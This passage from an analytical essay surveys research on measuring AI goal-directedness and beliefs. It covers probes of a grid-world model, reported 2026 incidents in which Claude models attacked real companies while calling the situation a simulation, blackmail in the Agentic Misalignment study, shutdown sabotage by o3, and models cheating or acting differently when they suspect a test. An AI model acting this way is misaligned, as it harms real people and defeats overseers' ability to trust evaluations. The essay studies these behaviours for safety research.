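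The best probe identified about 70% of the map's squares correctly. It nearly always marked the goal's true position, but it also marked neighboring squares as the goal, and it was poor at identifying walls. Its single best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. On 11-by-11 grids, a simpler, linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly, compared with 76% for the best probe, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form.

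Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activations recorded before. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences, but the probe still got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would do that about once in a thousand tries, but routes often continue in a straight line, so simply guessing a straight line could also beat chance. The map probe's accuracy also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the surroundings and route with more specific information about the next step.

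On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, a comparison that behavior alone could not provide. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

One difficulty with this conclusion is that the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. If the map showed what the model believed, the model's moves should follow the map wherever it differs from the true grid. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 87% of moves were right on the true grid and 83% on the map. The published figures imply that on the largest grids about 13% of moves were right only on the map and another 13% only on the true grid, compared with about 1% and 9% on the smallest.

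Much of the mismatch may come from the probe, which can misread a position that the model represents correctly. Arghal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their choice of a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they considered several likely positions instead, the map fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But this test is also more lenient, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, regardless of what the model represents.

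They also tried to change the model's behavior by editing its activations. Using *activation patching*, they recorded activations on a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into a run on the original grid. Copying them at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer at once always did, but that is close to giving the model the other grid as input. A probe can read the goal's location from a single layer, yet editing that layer doesn't redirect the model, so being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network relies on that copy of it to choose its actions.

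### Weak ability or weak pursuit

A model that fails to reach a goal may be unable to do better, or it may not be making full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring goal-directedness relative to ability. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

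A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, but the model can take any number of measurements. To find out what the model is capable of, the researchers first record its errors on the smaller task of estimating one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

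Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters and two models both build towers averaging 16. The first measures well enough that it should be able to reach 17, so it scores $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$. The second measures so badly that 16 is the best it could do, so it scores 1, even though its towers are no taller on average.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Most models then picked the wrong blocks, even though picking the tallest blocks takes less precision than stating a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but then measured each block only once. The length of the conversation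 didn't explain the drop in measurements. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

These models are far behind current ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. The method assumes that the model understands how the small tasks fit together and tries at least as hard on them as on the large one. The researchers checked the first assumption by reading transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right plan.

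The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, so taking one measurement per block could mean it was pursuing one of those goals rather than none. A low score shows that inability isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't identify the competing goal. Similarly, the grid model's detours to useless keys weren't caused by difficulty finding the way, but they don't show which goal it was pursuing.

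### What looking inside could add

Two systems, such as a lookup table and a planner, can behave identically but work differently inside. Internal evidence can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that behavioral evidence can't.

However, scanning the robot's internal states doesn't make the test that hides dirt under a rug any more informative. Dirt that never affects the robot's inputs can't affect its internal states or its behavior, so a scan on Tuesday has the same chance of any given result as a scan on Monday. A scan on either day might still reveal a difference between robots with the floor goal and robots with the image goal. If 8 in 10 robots with the floor goal keep an internal estimate of dirt they can't currently see, and only 2 in 10 with the image goal do, finding such an estimate favors the floor goal by 4 to 1, even if no dirt is hidden under a rug.

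Getting those figures is the hard part, because it would require robots whose goals are already known, or a convincing account of how a goal shapes what happens inside a robot.

The CoinRun agent shows how an internal signal can mislead observers about an agent's goal. It combines an actor with a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But the agent went through the wall when it was passable, so anyone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

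### An early attempt to detect goal-directedness from activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, dealt with the lack of known examples by making their own. They reasoned that a reward available in only a few situations, which they call *sparse*, favors policies that look far ahead, while a *dense* reward, available almost everywhere, does not. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of reward had produced a policy. If the examples are half sparse and half dense, and the classifier gives probability $p$ to "sparse", the policy's goal-directedness is

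$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse})}{P(\pi \mid \text{dense})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a policy with $p = 0.9$ scores 9.

Researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 2, a language model, on math word problems. Some copies were graded on one token (a word or part of a word) per example, some on ten, and some on every token. A classifier that read the copies' activations also worked on copies trained with a different set of math problems. It rated the copies graded on one token as the most sparse, followed by those graded on ten and then those graded on every token.

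This shows that the way a model is graded in training leaves a detectable trace. Connecting that trace with goals requires a further argument, because all the copies were learning to predict solutions to math problems, and grading only one token per example also gives a model less to learn from.

Xu and Rivera's own checks on a simpler system, a taxi-driving game, were discouraging. They altered 70 to 80 of the 500 choices in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A classifier that read the policies directly rated the damaged ones about as goal-directed as the originals. They acknowledge that the classifier was not measuring coherence in that sense, and they call their wider tests in the game inconclusive.

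Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, so a probe trained on some of them may be useless on others. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese might internally represent only "something yellow", so no probe would find a representation of cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

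That result shows that the probes failed, but there may still have been something to find. A network's weights determine its behavior, so if the two tasks call for different answers, anyone could sort the networks by running them on a few examples. Xu and Rivera also had an easier problem, since their models were all copies of one original and probably still shared much of their internal organization. The objection is more serious for an evaluator who wants to use a probe on a system of a different design. The point about the yellow cheese applies to any design, and it is the familiar difficulty of deciding whether a goal concerns an input or its usual cause.

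### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Attributing a goal to a model partly means predicting what it would do if things were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with such predictions. The research came from a fellowship program at Anthropic, which uses such tools to assess its own models.

CHIVE is a system in which one language model looks for odd behavior in another and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

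Thousands of such experiments provided the material for a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would substantially change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

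- an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words
- a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into labeled features

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictors used the tools.

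The tools did influence the predictions, sometimes for the better. For the random-number error, one tool's output described the model as probably producing an integer "between min and max", which pointed to the names. Other outputs were misleading and canceled out such gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both, and the predictor needed the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described such a link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

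Earlier tests, in which researchers trained a secret or a quirk into a model, had been more encouraging. Tools often exposed the secret or quirk as a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. Success at finding planted goals may therefore be a poor predictor of success at finding goals that arise naturally.

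Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result. They don't know how well any predictor could do under this rule. They also can't tell whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

The caveats matter for Anthropic's published safety assessments, which use these tools in cases where no one can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that most behaviors in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behavior might leave clearer internal traces. The assessments also tend to concern what a model believed, for example that bypassing a permission was legitimate. Such a finding is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, which is again a claim about a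 changed situation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and testing them by intervention where possible. They also observe that most of the case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

Asking a model to predict its own behavior doesn't replace experimenting on it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the models improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. But a Llama model trained on the same data about a Qwen model predicted the Qwen model's behavior just as well as the Qwen model did. The improvement seems to have come from learning from experimental results, which an outside observer can also do.

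## Language models that misjudge whether their surroundings are real

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated, which made it urgent to understand what a model believed about its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet.

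Hidden dirt did not change the cleaning robot's inputs at all. These models' inputs were close to those from a very good simulation, but included genuine security certificates and the names of real companies. The models could therefore have detected that the consequences had changed from simulated to real, although the prompt said they were simulated.

Like the cleaning robot, the models may have carried on because they were fooled, or because they did not care whether the harm was real. They may also have been reckless, meaning they gave some weight to real harm but accepted a risk of it to finish the task. Investigators could use the small differences in the inputs to separate these explanations.

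### Evidence that the model explained away

In the most serious of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all of this a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that explanation in its first account, in July, but withdrew it in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said.

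One reason for the change was an experiment in which Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, out of context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model in the incident had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked, which was the statement in its prompt that there was no internet access. Suppose this made a simulation 100 times as probable as the real internet, and that each new piece of evidence was twice as probable if the internet was real. Seven independent pieces would then favor the real internet by $2^7 = 128$ to 1, enough to outweigh the prompt. The actual evidence wasn't independent, since an elaborate simulation could have produced all of it, but the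 model took nearly 1,900 actions without systematically testing whether the internet was real.

When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether real systems might be affected, the share of answers saying they might reached about 88% shortly after the model had settled on its plan. That share then fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero, although evidence that real systems were involved kept accumulating.

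### False belief, indifference or recklessness

Anthropic then edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from several points. Just before the model committed to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. But when an added line stated that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never took its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

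A simple model of choice helps to interpret these results. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to its surroundings being real, $b$ the value it puts on finishing the task, and $h$ the cost it assigns to real harm. It should carry on only if

$$b > p\,h, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{b}{h}$$

A model that puts the chance of real harm at 10% and carries on is acting as if finishing the task were worth more than a tenth of that harm. An indifferent model, for which $h$ is zero, would carry on even when it was certain the harm was real. Mythos 5 mostly stopped, so complete indifference is a poor explanation. A sincere false belief is too, because the model should then have become more cautious as its doubts grew. Recklessness would explain both results, though the added line was so blunt that it may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted.

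Anthropic's main finding is that the model's goal may have influenced its estimate of $p$, whereas the formula assumes that the model estimates $p$ before considering its goal. Anthropic describes the reasoning as biased because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Similarly, people who want to drive home sometimes persuade themselves that they are sober. Such a belief may be both false and sincere, but it is a poor excuse because the goal helped to produce it.

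The model may have persisted partly because it tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Tools that read the model's activations found hints of doubt that it didn't express, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

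### The same mistake for different reasons

Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, didn't think it was in a simulation. In 89% of its answers, it said the company was real. In 75% of its answers to another question, it said it had permission, apparently assuming the company was taking part in the exercise. Anthropic edited this evidence too.

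| Added to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a real, long-established business | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

An experimenter who tried only the business record would have seen no change in behavior and might have concluded that the model didn't care about harming real companies. The other two rows show that the model's behavior depended heavily on whether it had permission. The model was still reckless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

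A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, tried at length to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model had been fooled and cared about the truth. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

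When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the same model end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it had no goal of attacking anyone, and that its mistakes came largely from treating an impossible task as one it had to finish.

### What a model says and what it does

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026, during a similar exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model attacked a software maintainer unconnected to the test. The institute's researchers couldn't tell at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional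 scenario, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives during long tasks, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

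Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

Depending on the model, the models mentioned harm in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs. A direct question draws attention to harm, so the knowledge it brings out may not have been guiding the models' actions, much as an overtrained rat may refuse a food and still press the lever for it. The results could also mean that the models knew they were doing harm and didn't care. The behavior is equally dangerous under either explanation, but each calls for a different remedy.

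A weakness of all these follow-up experiments is that they really were simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly labeled at least part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognized the simulation too often.

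### Models that suspect a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email. A model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real or a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

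Blackmail was more than eight times as common in runs where the model said the scenario was real as in runs where it said it was a test, but the belief may not have caused the difference. The researchers grouped the runs by the belief the model stated instead of assigning beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to say "test" may also have affected what it did next.

Suppose that in half of all runs the model starts out cautious. It then says "test" 80% of the time and blackmails 10% of the time, whatever it has said. In the other half, it starts out bold, says "test" 20% of the time, and blackmails 60% of the time, again whatever it has said. Among the runs in which it says "real", the blackmail rate is

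$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.50$$

and among those in which it says "test", it is

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.20$$

In this example, the model's belief about whether the scenario is real has no effect, yet blackmail is two and a half times as common when the model says the scenario is real. A model's inclinations can also affect what it says about the situation, since a model already inclined to do something harmful may call the situation a simulation to justify it, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

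In the 2026 experiments, harm was associated with models saying that the situation was fake, whereas in Lynch and colleagues' experiment it was associated with models saying that it was real. This may partly be because "this is a test" can mean different things. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, describes two studies. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that a Gemini model behaved worse if it thought an artificial scenario was a puzzle or a hacking challenge. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but if it thinks it is playing a game, it may think it can do anything to win.

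Evaluators can get better evidence by controlling what the model is told about its environment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Some prompts began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the slightly older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the experimenter chose which runs received the sentence, a prior difference in caution can't explain the drop. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. The sentence may also have worked as a request for good behavior, without changing what the model believed.

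Stated suspicion is becoming too common to be useful for comparisons. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, but the remaining 4% of runs are too few, and probably too unusual, to show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

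Measuring how often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how the suspicion affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of evaluation awareness to a choice the model made, but the report gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

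Anthropic wants its models to behave the same way whether their surroundings are real or simulated. This invariance makes test results a better guide to what the models will do in use. It does not show whether their goals are good, because a model that causes harm in both situations is as invariant as one that avoids harm in both. The investigators were worried because Mythos 5 behaved almost identically whether the evidence suggested a real network or a fake one.

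### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were partway through a series of math problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered, sometimes even after being told to let the shutdown happen. The obvious interpretation was that these models had a drive to survive.

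Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

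The first figure, 93%, counts every run in which the model did anything except comply immediately, including trying to hand in answers early, so it is not the rate of sabotage. The third version also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes done nothing, believing that the instruction required this. With these clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

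The researchers conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more. In another version, the shutdown came only after the model had handed in its answers, and it complied every time. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist then. So by the causal test for separating means from ends, avoiding shutdown looks like a means of finishing the problems. The model's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a trick. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply at once without a warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

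Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. They regard this as further evidence that behavior in this setting depends on wording, though they accept that a mild preference for survival could remain. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

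A commenter on the DeepMind post accepted the data but not the explanation. The commenter argued that the model worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reasoning that people who worry about AI have long predicted. Under this argument, known as *instrumental convergence*, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Clear instructions outweighed that reason here, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a task. A team member replied that the goal of finishing one particular task explains everything they saw, without any general tendency to resist shutdown. The commenter answered that the same reasoning applied to many tasks would produce a general tendency, so there is no need to assume a separate one.

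The two sides agree that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive. They disagree about whether to call the behavior a misunderstanding, which better instructions can fix, or an early form of a general problem. DeepMind's experiments can't settle this, because clarifying the priority removed both the ambiguity and the reason to resist. An experimenter could separate the two by leaving the instructions vague and telling the model that another system will finish the problems if it shuts down. If the model then complies, the threat to the task was causing the resistance, but if it still hesitates, confusion about its instructions is the better explanation.

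### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of those researchers reported that their animals were forming sentences, but a closer look at recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim suggested that he was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming repeat several of the same mistakes by relying too much on striking anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what scheming is, and describing results in language that assumes human-like intentions.

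*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage from an article on Lynch and colleagues' experiments that is an example of anthropomorphic language. The passage says that the harmful behaviors "emerged not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". This claim was based mainly on what the models wrote before they acted. Anthropic's retraction a year later concerned the same kind of inference, although in that case the inference had made a model look more innocent than the later evidence suggested.

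Parts of this criticism have good replies. A single clear case shows that a system can do something, even if it doesn't show how often or why. The incidents of 2026 harmed or targeted real people and companies, so reckless behavior does occur outside contrived stories, though the incidents don't establish the same for scheming. Critics could reasonably doubt this earlier, since the same article said that Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use. Someone who follows Dennett can also use words like "wants" and "believes" to predict a model's behavior without claiming anything about its inner life. The complaint about control conditions is harder to answer, and later researchers have mostly responded by adding them. The edited transcripts of Opus 4.7, for example, compare evidence about reality with evidence about permission.

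### Separating real stakes, stated stakes and signs of a test

Most of these experiments changed two or three things at once. A better design would vary the following independently and assign each run to a combination at random:

- whether the consequences are real
- whether the model receives information that they are real
- whether there are signs that someone is testing its conduct

The real consequences have to be small, reversible and limited to people who have agreed to take part. For instance, an agent that manages payments might be able to finish its task sooner by taking money from another account. The money is a few of the evaluator's dollars in half of the runs and play money in the other half. Within each half, the account's documentation describes the money as real in half of the runs. A sentence about a benchmark of agent behavior appears in half of the runs of each of these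 four kinds, which makes eight combinations.

The table gives invented rates at which three kinds of model might take the money.

| What the model cares about | Described as real, no sign of a test | Described as real, sign of a test | Described as play money, no sign of a test | Described as play money, sign of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming anyone | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Not getting a bad mark for conduct | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
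| Only finishing the task | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the model doubts what it reads, the first row changes. A model that cares about harm might conclude from a sign of a test that the "real" money is fake, so its rate in the second column could rise, perhaps to 20%. But the same sign lowers the rate of a model that only wants a good mark, so the two models' rates would still differ.

With 50 runs of each combination, the evaluator can compare 200 runs with 200 others for each factor, which gives about an 85% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%. The evaluator can also ask separate copies of the model what they believe, to check that the descriptions and signs had the intended effect, without using the answers to sort the runs.

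The table has no column for whether the money is real, because that can't affect a model whose inputs are the same either way. Varying it is still a useful way to check for clues the evaluator has overlooked. Using real money also makes the descriptions true some of the time. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model that has only seen the words "this is real" in tests would have little reason to believe them.
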